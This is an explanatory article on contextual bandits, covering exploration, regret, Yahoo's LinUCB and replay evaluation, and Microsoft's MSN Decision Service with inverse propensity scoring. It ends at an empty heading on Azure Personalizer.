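# Contextual bandits in news recommendation, online advertising and treatment allocation, and why their feedback attracts manipulation

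## What a contextual bandit is and how it learns

A contextual bandit is a machine-learning system that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. Each time, it receives facts about the situation, picks one action from a set of options, and learns only from the result of the action it picked. News sites use contextual bandits to choose the story at the top of a page, and advertising companies use them to choose which advertisement a visitor sees. Researchers have also tried them in health care, for example to decide whether a phone should prompt its owner to take a walk.

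The results the system learns from are mostly things people do, such as whether they click, buy or walk. Someone who can produce those results on purpose can therefore influence what the system chooses next, for other people as well as for themselves. How much influence they have depends a good deal on how the system learns.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name "bandit" to an imagined gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out differently. The gambler can find the best machine only by putting money into all of them, including the bad ones. Researchers call this the multi-armed bandit problem and refer to each possible action as an "arm". In the contextual version, the gambler sees some information before each pull, and the best machine may depend on it.

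### The learning loop

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft service that uses one protocol for news sites and for cloud-computing controllers alike. With the learning step added, a round runs as follows:

1. A context x arrives. This is the list of facts known before the choice, written as numbers: a reader's location, say, or the time of day.
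2. The system chooses an action a. It does so with a policy, a rule that maps each context to an action or to probabilities over actions.
3. The system records a reward r, the result it is trying to maximise. On a news site r is usually 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
4. The system adds (x, a, r) to its data and updates its estimates, which changes its later choices.

With clicks as the reward, an article's average reward is its click-through rate, the share of showings that readers click.

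Someone has to decide what counts as the reward, and the right choice is rarely obvious. Slivkins describes reward metrics as convenient stand-ins for something slower and harder to measure, such as long-term revenue or customer satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues note that rewards arrive anywhere from seconds to days after the choice, often through a separate data path, and that quick clicks on "clickbait" can make a system favour those articles for a while.

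Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret: the reward it lost, over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best action for each context. Write μ(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x, and a* for the action with the highest average in that context. After T rounds the regret is

R(T) = Σₜ [ μ(xₜ, aₜ*) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A round adds nothing to the sum if the system chose the best action. The operator of a live site cannot calculate R(T), because it depends on the averages that the system is trying to estimate, so it is used in proofs and simulations. The benchmark can also vary. Langford and Zhang (2007), in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, compare the algorithm with the best policy in a given set, a lower standard than the best conceivable policy.

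### A worked example

Suppose a news site has one slot to fill and two topics to choose from. Half of its readers are young, and the two halves have different tastes. Here are some made-up click rates:

| | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Young readers | 6% | 2% |
| Other readers | 2% | 5% |

A site that always shows sport gets clicks on 4% of visits, the average of 6% for young readers and 2% for everyone else. Always showing politics gets 3.5%. Showing sport to the young and politics to everyone else gets 5.5%. Choosing by group does better only because the best topic differs between the groups. If the other readers also preferred sport, age would not affect the choice.

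Only someone who has already seen the table can choose the 5.5% policy. A system without the table must try both topics on both groups. This is called exploration, which means choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. Suppose the system picks a topic by coin toss on 10% of visits and follows the by-group policy on the other 90%. The coin toss averages 3.75%, so the site as a whole averages 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 3.75% = 5.325%.

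Across 100,000 visits, that comes to 5,325 expected clicks instead of 5,500, a regret of 175. Always showing sport would give a regret of 1,500. The figure of 175 slightly underestimates the system's regret because it assumes that the system has already found the right policy and explores only to keep checking it. The system loses more clicks while it is still learning.

### Partial feedback

When a young reader sees a sport headline and clicks, the system learns something about young readers and sport, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on politics. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback, while theorists, including Slivkins, often call it "bandit feedback". By contrast, Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did. A shop that sells a song gets an amount of feedback between these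 two cases, because a customer who pays one price would also have paid any lower one.

Under partial feedback, a system's choices determine what data it collects. If the site in the example had followed the by-group policy from the start, without exploring, its log would contain a 6% click rate for sport and 5% for politics. An analyst who looked only at those two rates could conclude that sport is the better topic and switch the whole site to it, which would lower the site's click rate from 5.5% to 4%. A longer log would not prevent this mistake, because it would still contain no older readers who had seen a sport headline.

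Bad luck can also cause lasting errors. Suppose a "greedy" system shows sport and politics to 20 young readers each, then always shows whichever topic has the higher click rate so far, without exploring further. There is a 29% chance that none of the 20 readers shown sport clicks, even though sport's true click rate is 6%, and a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 shown politics does. Both happen together about one time in ten. The system then shows young readers politics permanently, because its estimate for sport is zero and can't change unless sport is shown again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the theory, uses this failure of the greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration.

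If the system overestimates an action's reward, it shows the action often, and the responses of ordinary readers soon pull the estimate down. But if the estimate is too low, the system stops showing the action, and only exploration can supply the evidence to correct it. This is true whether the error came from chance, a logging fault or a dishonest click, because all three enter the data as the same reward, r.

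Exploration loses clicks, and it may not always be necessary. Slivkins reports theoretical results from 2018 in which greedy algorithms do well if the contexts are diverse enough. Roughly, a varied stream of visitors leads even a greedy system to try its actions in many different situations. The site described above can't rely on this because it sorts its readers into only two broad categories.

### Three exploration rules

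**Epsilon-greedy** picks an action at random with probability ε (10% in the worked example) and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The rule is simple and the reward lost to exploration is easy to predict, but its random picks try a hopeless action as often as one that is nearly the best.

An **upper confidence bound** algorithm estimates each action's reward, adds a margin of uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. Actions with few trials have wide margins, so the system keeps trying them until the evidence counts against them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, which applies this rule with a linear model of the reward.

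Under **Thompson sampling**, the system's chance of choosing an action equals the probability that the action is the best one, given the data so far. In practice, the system draws one plausible version of its model at random and acts as though that version were true. *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018) describes the method as a very effective heuristic for balancing exploration against immediate reward.

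Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε keeps exploring at the same rate, so in the example it loses 175 clicks in every 100,000 visits for as long as the site runs. An engineer can lower ε over time, and Slivkins shows that, for a bandit without context, a suitable schedule holds the regret after T rounds to roughly T^(2/3), leaving out constants and slow-growing factors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives √(AT) as the best achievable rate for A actions and T rounds, and an upper confidence bound algorithm attains it. For two actions and a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √(AT) is about 1,400.

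These rates hold if the averages stay constant, but on real sites the averages change. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of many readers at once. A system that has almost stopped exploring can't detect that its older readers have become interested in sport, which is a good reason to keep exploring despite losing the 175 clicks.

A site with two groups of readers could run a separate bandit for each. But 20 yes-or-no facts about each reader give more than a million possible contexts, most of which the system will rarely or never see. Practical systems therefore fit a model that applies what they learn from one reader or article to similar ones. Extra facts tend to slow learning at first but improve the choices in the long run.

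Slivkins's rule of thumb for simple linear models is that the number of clicks received while tastes stay stable should be much larger than the number of actions times the number of features. In his example, a news site has 100 visitors a second, a click rate of at least 2%, and tastes that hold for a week. That gives about 1.2 million clicks, compared with 12 for four topics times three features. A clinical trial with a few hundred patients has far fewer outcomes to learn from.

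### How contextual bandits differ from related methods

In supervised learning, a program receives a picture, predicts "dog" or "cat", and then receives the true label. The label shows whether each possible prediction is correct, including those the program did not make. The program therefore has no need to explore, and an engineer can test a new program on old data. Bandit data does not allow such tests directly. Langford and Zhang showed that choosing actions at random makes them possible, provided that the analyst weights each reward by the inverse of the action's propensity, the probability with which the system chose it.

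Website owners more often compare policies with an A/B test. They send one random share of visitors to policy A and another to policy B, then compare the averages. The method is easy to understand, but a visit counts only towards the policy that served it, so each additional policy needs its own share of the traffic. With a log of randomised actions, each visit can help evaluate many policies. For example, with ten groups of readers and four topics, there are over a million ways to assign a topic to each group. If an older reader is randomly shown politics, that visit is evidence about every policy that would have made the same choice, which is a quarter of them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of one billion policies evaluated with the amount of data needed for 21 A/B tests. A bandit also shifts visitors towards the better actions while the results are still coming in, whereas the usual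 A/B test keeps its split until the end.

A bandit that ignores context can learn only that sport does better than politics on average, so it would reach 4% at best on the example site. Li and colleagues treat this kind of bandit as the special case of a contextual bandit in which the user and the available actions are the same in every round.

Unlike full reinforcement learning, a contextual bandit leaves out the effect of an action on later situations. In Langford and Zhang's definition, every context is a fresh random draw that the system does not control. In chess, by contrast, a move changes which positions come next, and a player may give up a piece now for a better position later. A bandit cannot make such a trade because it counts only the reward of the current round.

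The simplification makes learning far easier, but it is false in many applications. A reader who falls for a misleading headline may click today and stay away next week. The system records the click as a success and never counts the reader's later absence against the headline. Similarly, a phone owner who gets too many prompts may start to ignore them.

### Origins of the idea

The first application was medicine. In 1933, William R. Thompson published the idea behind Thompson sampling with medical trials in mind. If one treatment starts to look better partway through a trial, more of the remaining patients can receive it. In 1952, the statistician Herbert Robbins formulated the version of the problem that researchers now study, in a paper on the sequential design of experiments. Michael Woodroofe added a context in 1979, also with clinical trials in mind.

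For a long time the contextual problem had no settled name. Li and colleagues list "bandits with covariate", "bandits with side information" and "associative reinforcement learning" among the alternatives. The term "contextual bandit" comes from Langford and Zhang, although the proceedings page for their paper still has "side information" in the title. By then the motivation had shifted from treating patients to applications on the web. Langford and Zhang's problem was to match advertisements to web pages, with the page as the context, the advertisement as the arm, and the money from a click as the reward. Langford worked at Yahoo, and three years later he and colleagues tested a contextual bandit on recorded traffic from the company's front page.

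## Yahoo's front page: choosing the lead story

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page was the Today Module. It showed four articles in a row of small pictures with titles, and featured one of them above the row with a large picture and a short summary. This lead story received a large share of the panel's clicks. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the problem of choosing the lead story for each visitor.

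Yahoo's editors kept a pool of 16 articles, adding new ones every few hours and removing stories that had faded. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes the software that Yahoo built in about 2008 to choose the lead story from this pool. (Deepak Agarwal of Yahoo is not the Agarwal of the Microsoft paper.) An article lasted six to eight hours, and the page received thousands of views a second. Before Yahoo had the software, editors also picked the lead story, and all visitors saw the same one at any given time.

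In bandit terms, the articles in the pool are the actions and a click on the lead story is the reward. The pool changes during the day, so the system has only a few hours to learn about an article before it leaves.

Yahoo set aside a small random share of its traffic, the "random bucket", and showed those visitors articles from the pool regardless of popularity. Every five minutes the software re-estimated the click rates, and an article that did well in the random bucket could move to the main page. The site was in effect running epsilon-greedy across its whole audience. The test of LinUCB depended on the random bucket's log of randomly chosen articles and their clicks.

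### From a thousand facts to six numbers

Li and colleagues started with 1,193 numbers describing each reader. These covered gender, one of ten age bands, one of about 200 locations, and about 1,000 yes-or-no categories that summarised what the person had done on Yahoo's sites. Each article had 83 numbers, based on its web address and on topics that editors had tagged.

That is too many for a system that learns about each article separately. By Slivkins's rule of thumb, 16 articles and 1,193 features call for far more than 19,000 clicks while tastes stay stable, whereas 16 articles and six features call for far more than 96. Li and colleagues also point out that storing and fetching so much information about every visitor would cost too much on a live site. They compressed the list in three steps, using clicks from the random bucket of September 2008:

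1. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict a click from every pairing of a reader fact with an article fact.
2. For each reader, they combined the fitted weights of that reader's own facts. The result was a list of 83 numbers, each showing roughly how much the reader liked one kind of article.
3. They sorted readers with similar lists into five clusters and described each reader by closeness to each cluster. The five closeness scores add up to 1. A sixth number, always equal to 1, gives the model a baseline.

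A reader might be represented as (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 1). The clusters group people by predicted taste, so a student and a pensioner belong in the same cluster if the model predicts they will click the same stories.

### LinUCB step by step

LinUCB assumes that an article's click rate is a weighted sum of the reader's six numbers. Each article has its own weights, and the algorithm learns them from clicks. For every article a it stores a 6×6 matrix A_a, which records what kinds of reader have seen the article, and a list of six numbers b_a, which records what kinds have clicked it. When editors add an article, A_a starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and b_a starts as zeros. When a reader with numbers x arrives, LinUCB does the following:

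1. It estimates the weights of each article as θ_a = A_a⁻¹ b_a and predicts a click rate of θ_aᵀx. This is ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that pulls the weights towards zero when there is little data.
2. It calculates a bonus for uncertainty, α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x), where α is a number that the engineer sets.
3. It adds the prediction and the bonus and shows the article with the highest total.
4. It observes the reward r and updates the chosen article only: A_a becomes A_a + xxᵀ, and b_a becomes b_a + rx.

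The formulas are easier to follow with a single feature that equals 1 for every reader. The matrix A_a is then just the number of showings plus one, and b_a is the number of clicks. An article with c clicks in n showings scores

c / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1).

Take α = 0.2 and two articles, one well known to the system and one new:

| | Showings | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
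| Article A | 100 | 5 | 0.0495 | 0.0199 | 0.069 |
| Article B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| Article B, five showings later | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0667 | 0.067 |

LinUCB shows article B, even though nobody has clicked it. This is reasonable because an article with a true click rate of 5% gets no clicks in three showings 86% of the time. With so few showings, a single click, honest or not, would change B's score a lot. If the next five readers ignore B too, its score falls to 0.067 and LinUCB switches to A.

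Eight showings without a click are still weak evidence against B, since an article exactly as good as A would have such a run about two times in three. But LinUCB will show B again, whereas the greedy system in the earlier example stopped showing sport. Each showing of A shrinks A's bonus, so even if A keeps getting clicks on 5% of its showings, B's score will overtake A's again after about 40 more.

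With more than one feature, the bonus depends on the reader as well as the article. Suppose one feature marks young readers, another marks older readers, and an article has had 1,000 showings, all to young readers. Its bonus is 0.006 for the next young reader and 0.2 for an older one. The larger bonus makes LinUCB more likely to show the article to older readers, for whom there is no data yet.

The theory behind the bonus gives α a value of about 2.36 for 95% confidence, at which B would need 68 showings without a click, instead of 8, to fall behind A. Li and colleagues warn that this value may be too cautious in practice, and they set α by trying different values on one day of recorded traffic. The algorithm failed to find the good articles when α was too small and wasted visits on bad ones when it was too large.

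This version of LinUCB, which Li and colleagues call "disjoint", learns about each article separately, so clicks on fifty earlier tennis stories don't help it predict clicks on a new one. Their "hybrid" version adds 36 features, each the product of one of the reader's six numbers and one of six numbers describing the article. All articles share the weights on these features, so clicks on old stories help predict clicks on new ones.

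### Replay evaluation

Testing LinUCB live would have required building it into Yahoo's production system and risking a worse front page. An ordinary log could not replace the live test because it recorded readers' responses only to the stories they were shown.

Li and colleagues solved this with the random bucket. Their method, replay evaluation, goes through the recorded visits in order:

1. Give the algorithm the reader's features and the articles that were available at the time.
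2. Let it pick an article.
3. If its pick is the article that the reader actually saw, count the visit, and let the algorithm learn from the click or the lack of one.
4. If its pick is a different article, discard the visit. The algorithm learns nothing from it.

With K articles in the pool, a random choice matches the algorithm's pick with probability 1/K. This holds for every reader and every pick, so the visits where the two match are a fair sample of all visits. Every article had the same propensity, so the analyst doesn't need to weight the rewards. Li and colleagues prove that, if visits are independent draws from the same population, any sequence of events is exactly as likely in replay as on the live site. Unlike a test of a fixed policy, replay lets an algorithm learn as it goes.

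The drawback of replay is that it keeps only one event in K, where K is the number of articles in the pool. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) put the pool at about 20 articles in November 2009. With a pool of that size, replay keeps about 1.8 million of 36 million recorded visits.

The randomness is essential. Yahoo's engineers had earlier tried to compare algorithms on logs of articles chosen by editors, but Agarwal and colleagues report that the differences between algorithms in those logs did not match the differences on live traffic.

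Even with random logs, the proof covers only the average over many replays, so a single replay can mislead. The 2011 paper gives an artificial example in which one of two articles always gets a click and the other never does. An algorithm picks one based on the first visitor and then shows it permanently. Its average click rate is 50%, but every run gives either 100% or 0%, however long the log. Real algorithms varied much less. When Li and colleagues replayed LinUCB 100 times on random halves of a log of about four million visits, the standard deviation of its click rate was 1.1% of the mean.

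### The results

The main test used about 36 million events from the random bucket of 3–9 May 2009. Yahoo did not disclose its click rates, so Li and colleagues divided each result by the click rate from choosing stories at random. A ratio of 1.5 means 50% more clicks than random choice.

The researchers assumed that, on the live site, an algorithm would explore on a small share of visits and show the article with the highest current estimate of click-through rate on the remaining visits. The figures below cover only those remaining visits. In the last column, the algorithm could learn from only 1% of the data.

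| Algorithm | Information about the reader | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | None | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | None | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, one per segment | Nearest of five clusters | 1.742 | 1.245 |
| UCB, one per segment | Nearest of five clusters | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, disjoint | Six numbers | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | Six numbers, plus 36 shared features | 1.730 | 1.482 |

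The paper's best-known result is that disjoint LinUCB reached a relative click rate of 1.795, 12.5% higher than epsilon-greedy's 1.596. Li and colleagues also scored a policy that ignored the reader but knew in hindsight which articles had the highest click rates. It reached only 1.615, so the gain had to come from showing different stories to different people rather than from better exploration alone. In the most extreme case, choosing the right readers for an article raised its relative click rate from 1.31 to 3.03.

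Most of LinUCB's gain, though, came from the clusters, which the researchers had built months earlier. Running a separate, context-free UCB algorithm in each of the five clusters gives a lift of 11.6%, or 93% of LinUCB's gain, without fitting a regression during the test. Li and colleagues say the similarity is no coincidence. About 85% of readers had more than half of their closeness score on a single cluster, and about 40% had more than 0.8 on one. For those readers, the six numbers are little more than a cluster label.

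The method of exploration mattered more on the exploring visits, which are not in the table. Epsilon-greedy scored 1.326 there, UCB without context 1.569, and disjoint LinUCB 1.647. UCB therefore achieved about three quarters of LinUCB's advantage over epsilon-greedy without using any information about the reader.

LinUCB has a clearer advantage when data is scarce. With 1% of the data, the hybrid version beats epsilon-greedy by 20.1% and the segmented UCB by 6%. With all the data, it falls behind both the segmented UCB and disjoint LinUCB. Sharing evidence between articles helps when each article has few clicks. Li and colleagues used the 1% test to imitate a site with the same traffic as Yahoo but a much larger pool of articles than Yahoo's hand-picked one.

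### Replay against live traffic

All of these figures come from replay, so no visitor in the test saw a page that LinUCB had chosen. An earlier live experiment at Yahoo gives a reason to treat the figures with caution.

For a month, Agarwal and colleagues ran four methods at once on separate random groups of visitors. Editors chose the lead story for one group. Another group saw whichever article was currently most popular, and the remaining two saw choices that took the visitor's age and gender into account. All three automatic methods got 30% to 60% more clicks than the editors' choices. But the two personalised methods did no better than showing everyone the most popular article, a result the researchers called shocking.

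The researchers traced the small benefit of personalisation to the pool of articles, because editors looked for stories that would appeal to everyone. Some articles appealed especially to men or to women, but the pool almost always held another that both groups liked more. Knowing a reader's gender therefore helped little, just as knowing a reader's age doesn't help in the earlier example where everyone prefers sport. When the researchers divided readers by age and gender, the most popular article overall was also the best one for the segment about 65% of the time, and perfect personalisation would have added only about 1% to clicks.

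That 1% is hard to reconcile with a lift of 12.5%. The clusters in the LinUCB test reflected taste, which may predict clicks better than age and gender, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the engineers had also tried location and past behaviour on live traffic and found no significant improvement. The editors' pool may have become more varied by May 2009. Replay also leaves out some features of the live page, such as editors forcing a story into the lead position or visitors tiring of a story they have seen several times.

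The 2011 paper checked replay against live traffic. For ten days in November 2009, the replayed click rate of Yahoo's most-popular method stayed close to its live click rate every day, once the researchers counted repeated views of a story by the same person as one view. In May and June 2010, they ran a contextual bandit on the live page for 18 days, with two to three million views a day. The bandit used a separate logistic regression for each article, rather than LinUCB, to predict clicks from the visitor's age, gender and other features.

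Editors' interventions changed the live click rates by a different amount each day, so Li and colleagues published the ratio of replayed to live clicks instead of the click rates themselves. They then compared the ratios for the contextual model and the most-popular method. If replay misjudged both methods by the same factor, a plot of one ratio against the other would have a slope of 1, but the slope was 1.113. An earlier comparison, between the most-popular method and a version of it with 18 age and gender segments, had given 1.019.

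The researchers conclude that replay ranks methods reliably, which seems fair for large differences. But if the slope of 1.113 is read as a simple ratio, replay and live traffic disagreed by about 11% on how the contextual model compared with simple popularity. That is nearly as large as LinUCB's 12.5% lift. The lift is good evidence that personalisation could find extra clicks in the recorded traffic, but much weaker evidence of what Yahoo would have gained by deploying LinUCB.

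### Later use and the public click log

Yahoo continued to automate the Today Module under the name C.O.R.E., for Content Optimization and Relevance Engine. Search Engine Watch (2011) reported a 270% increase in clicks and 45,000 versions of the module every five minutes. Battelle Media (2012) repeated Yahoo's figure of a 300% increase in the homepage's click-through rate and noted that editors could still override the system at any time. According to Digiday's *Inside Yahoo's Content Algorithm*, Yahoo counted a billion clicks a month on the module.

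These company figures cover a whole system over several years, during which much else on the page could have changed, so they do not isolate the effect of any one algorithm. They are also not comparable with the 30% to 60% from the month-long experiment, which had a control group. In a lecture at Rutgers University, Agarwal (2011) said that Yahoo had deployed several research methods on its sites around the world, with the front page as his main example. It is unclear how much of LinUCB these methods included.

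The click log has outlasted the module, and researchers outside Yahoo can replay an anonymised version to test their own algorithms. *Yahoo! Dataset* (Alami, Mahfoud and Achab, 2024) catalogued it as research data 15 years after the visits. Researchers have also falsified some of the log's clicks to study attacks. In January 2016, Yahoo released a separate, much larger collection, containing 110 billion records of readers' interactions with Yahoo sites between February and May 2015 (Fortune, 2016). *Yahoo Releases Machine Learning Dataset for Academic Researchers* (Campus Technology, 2016) gives its uncompressed size as 13.5 terabytes.

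The LinUCB paper won an award for lasting influence in 2023, when it had more than 2,730 citations. In the announcement, IW3C2's *The International World Wide Web Conference Committee Selects “A Contextual-Bandit Approach”* (2023), Lihong Li said that Amazon, Netflix, the New York Times and Microsoft's Azure Personalizer later used contextual bandits and their variants.

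## Microsoft's MSN: a bandit as a production service

Yahoo's engineers built their software for one panel on one page. John Langford, a co-author of the LinUCB paper, later worked with colleagues at Microsoft on the Decision Service, a contextual bandit that any website could plug in. They tried it on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. According to a Microsoft project timeline, the first tests took place in September 2015 and the service was running on all of MSN's traffic by January 2016. Agarwal and colleagues, the Microsoft team, describe a narrower rollout, with the service as the default for all logged-in users.

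The team had seen earlier projects fail because of faulty records and outdated models, so it designed the algorithm and the whole loop around it.

### One visit, step by step

When a reader opens the MSN homepage, editors have already chosen and ranked a pool of articles, typically a few dozen. The service decides which article gets the top slot in a segment of the page, unless the editors have locked that slot. For a logged-in reader, the context includes age, location and the topics of stories the person has clicked before. For anyone else it is only the location. The visit then goes through five steps:

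1. **Explore.** Software on MSN's own server chooses an article by epsilon-greedy, with ε set to 33%.
2. **Log.** At that moment the server records the context x, the article a and its propensity p, under an ID for the visit.
3. **Join.** If the reader clicks, the reader's browser reports the click and the ID directly to the service. The service waits 10 minutes, attaches the reward to the record, and enters 0 if no click has arrived.
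4. **Learn.** The learner updates a linear model with the finished record (x, a, r, p).
5. **Deploy.** MSN's servers receive a new model every 5 minutes.

A click can therefore change what other readers see within about a quarter of an hour.

In step 3, MSN's server learns of a click only from a message sent by the reader's device, and whoever controls the device can in principle send that message without reading anything. Agarwal and colleagues list four kinds of failure that their design should prevent (biased feedback, faulty data collection, changing conditions and weak monitoring), but they do not list deliberately false clicks.

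### Waiting for the reward

The service waits the full 10 minutes because only then is the absence of a click certain, although a click may arrive after two seconds and the service can turn an event into an updated model in about seven. A learner that trained on each reward as it arrived would receive clicks before non-clicks, and the quickest clicks first. Articles that people click on impulse would look better than they are until the other results came in, so clickbait could briefly bias the system. Holding every record for the same length of time prevents this.

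To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues took recorded MSN data and moved the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The policy's estimated performance in training was then 1.3 times its performance on test data from the same day. The factor was 1.7 with a constant learning rate, the setting used at another customer.

Ten minutes is a reasonable wait for a click on a headline, but some rewards take weeks. Thumbtack, an online marketplace, uses a contextual bandit to choose push notifications, with the aim of increasing later conversions, such as bookings. Conversions arrive too late to train the bandit, so the company trains it on a substitute reward that arrives sooner (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026, *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*).

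A substitute can lead to bad choices even when it correlates well with the true outcome. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues built one that had a correlation of +0.77 with the true outcome across individual users. But the message with the worst true outcome raised the substitute most, for everyone who received it. A policy that maximised the substitute chose that message and produced 50% less of the true outcome than choosing messages at random. In Thumbtack's own data, the substitute ranked five messages in nearly the reverse order of their conversions (a rank correlation of −0.80), although five messages are too few to rule out chance.

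### Inverse propensity scoring

The service stores the propensity so that engineers can use old records to test a policy that has never run. Their method, inverse propensity scoring, keeps the records in which the tested policy π would have made the same choice as the live system, divides each reward by its propensity, and averages over all N records:

ips(π) = (1/N) Σₜ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} · rₜ / pₜ

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two choices agree and 0 if they don't.

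This works because the propensity cancels out. If π would choose action a in context x, and the live system chose a with probability p, then the record contributes r/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is p × μ(x, a)/p = μ(x, a), which is the average reward that π would have earned in that context. Averaging over all contexts gives the policy's true average reward.

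Consider the earlier site with sport and politics, and suppose it shows every reader sport with probability 0.8 and politics with probability 0.2. An engineer wants to know how the site would do if it showed sport to young readers and politics to everyone else. With 10,000 visits and the click rates from the earlier table, the log would on average look like this:

| Reader and topic | Propensity | Visits | Clicks | Same choice as tested policy? | Clicks ÷ propensity |
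|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, sport | 0.8 | 4,000 | 240 | Yes | 300 |
| Young, politics | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | No | 0 |
| Other, sport | 0.8 | 4,000 | 80 | No | 0 |
| Other, politics | 0.2 | 1,000 | 50 | Yes | 250 |

The weighted clicks add up to 550 out of 10,000, which gives the correct rate of 5.5%. The plain click rate in the 5,000 matching records is 290/5,000, or 5.8%, which is too high because four fifths of those records come from young readers. Yahoo's replay method avoided this problem by using only logs in which every article had the same propensity. Inverse propensity scoring can also use logs from a system that favours some actions.

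The estimate depends on correct propensities. Suppose a fault logs the propensity of politics as 0.5 instead of 0.2. The 50 clicks in the last row then count as 100 instead of 250, and the estimate drops to 4.0%. That is also the estimate for showing sport to everyone, so the engineer would see no reason to personalise the page. If the site had never shown politics to older readers, the last row would be empty and the estimate would be 3.0%.

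The formula also includes no check that a reward is genuine, so in this example a click on politics counts as five clicks whether or not a person made it.

Large weights can make estimates unreliable even when every click is genuine. MSN explores on a third of visits, so if its pool holds 20 articles, the article the model ranks highest has a propensity of about 0.69 and each of the others has 0.0165. A click on one of the others counts as about 61 clicks, so a few chance clicks can distort an estimate. The margin of error that Agarwal and colleagues give depends on the number of records multiplied by the smallest propensity. Halving the exploration rate would therefore double the number of records needed for the same precision.

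The number of policies matters much less. By the same formula, at 95% confidence, testing a billion policies takes about eight times as many records as testing one. But a margin of error small enough for ranking very different policies may be too large to detect a small improvement. Lee and colleagues warn that a carelessly calculated confidence interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is.

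Complex, a media website, began with epsilon-greedy. Microsoft's researchers then used its logged data to test other exploration algorithms, learning rates and features, and found settings with higher estimated click rates without running another live experiment.

Some systems already have full feedback. Microsoft's cloud division used to wait 10 minutes before moving an unresponsive machine's work elsewhere. Waiting the full time also showed what would have happened after any shorter wait, so the team could simulate every option, and it estimated that a contextual policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once such a policy acts early, the team no longer learns whether the machine would have recovered, so it needs exploration and propensities.

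### Live results

Before MSN adopted the service, it ran an A/B test comparing the service with the order its editors chose. The editors were a strong baseline because they had beaten MSN's previous attempts at machine learning. Over two weeks, the service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% on a segment called the Slate. On the Panel, which had ten times the traffic, the increase was 5.3%. If the two segments started with similar click-through rates, the Panel gained about twice as many extra clicks as the Slate.

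Sessions per reader and average session length held steady or improved. This is some evidence that the extra clicks did not come from misleading headlines, although two weeks is too short to detect readers who slowly lose interest in a site.

At Complex, with only about 35,000 events a day, the service got over 30% more clicks than the editors' order. The daily improvement ranged from 7% to 112%, compared with 18% to 55% at MSN.

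TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements inside apps, reported 18% more revenue. Its previous system was an epsilon-greedy bandit without context, so this comparison comes closer than the other two to measuring what context adds. The gain is not far from the 12.5% that LinUCB gained over epsilon-greedy in Yahoo's replay.

These figures are approximate. The introduction to the same paper gives improvements of between 14% and 25% for its three live customers, which does not match the detailed results. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later reported average improvements of 26% for MSN and 30% for Complex, where the service ran for more than two years. It also reported 60% more clicks in a two-week trial on the Xbox home screen, but that trial compared the service with random choice. Yahoo's epsilon-greedy algorithm, which used no information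 about the reader, had beaten random choice by the same margin.

### Old models and faulty logs

A model of what news people want to read goes out of date quickly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On day 2 it got 73% of the click rate of a policy trained that day, and on day 3 it got 46%.

A new policy can learn quickly at MSN's scale. In a test on one day of recorded data, it overtook the editors after 65,000 visits, which take about a minute at 1,000 requests a second. By the end of the day it was 42% ahead. MSN resets the learning rate every day so that the learner responds strongly to new data. A mistake in the model should therefore fade within days, but a burst of unusual clicks soon after a reset is likely to have more influence than the same burst later.

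Faults in the log are harder to notice than an old model, because they can make a policy look good in training. Agarwal and colleagues simulated several that they had met in practice. They trained policies on a randomly chosen 80% of a day's MSN data, with a fault added, and tested them on the remaining 20%. With correct data, the estimate from training was within 5% of the test result. With faulty data, the two differed by these factors:

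| Fault | How the researchers simulated it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Some rewards arrive early | Moved clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3× |
| Wrong propensity | Overrode 10% of the recorded actions | 3.0× |
| The choice leaks into the context | Added a feature that marks the chosen article | 8.7× |
| A feature changes after the choice | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2× |
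| A feature is missing | Removed the reader's demographic details | 2.4× |

When an editor replaces the algorithm's article with breaking news, many systems log the wrong propensity, pairing the editor's article with the probability of the algorithm's choice. The leak in the third row is the most damaging error because a model trained on it can predict clicks from information that does not yet exist when the system chooses an article. The Decision Service prevents most of these errors by recording the context, action and propensity together at the time of the choice.

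The service also makes its random choices repeatable by generating each one from the visit's ID, so an engineer can rerun a day offline and look for where the rerun differs from the original. This revealed lost data in some cases, and in another it helped trace a badly performing MSN model to a bug in the learning software.

Operators can also run inverse propensity scoring continuously and return to a safe policy when the live one performs worse. Several customers planned alerts for this. Such an alert compares policies by their recorded clicks, so it can detect a bad model but not false clicks.

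### Azure Personalizer

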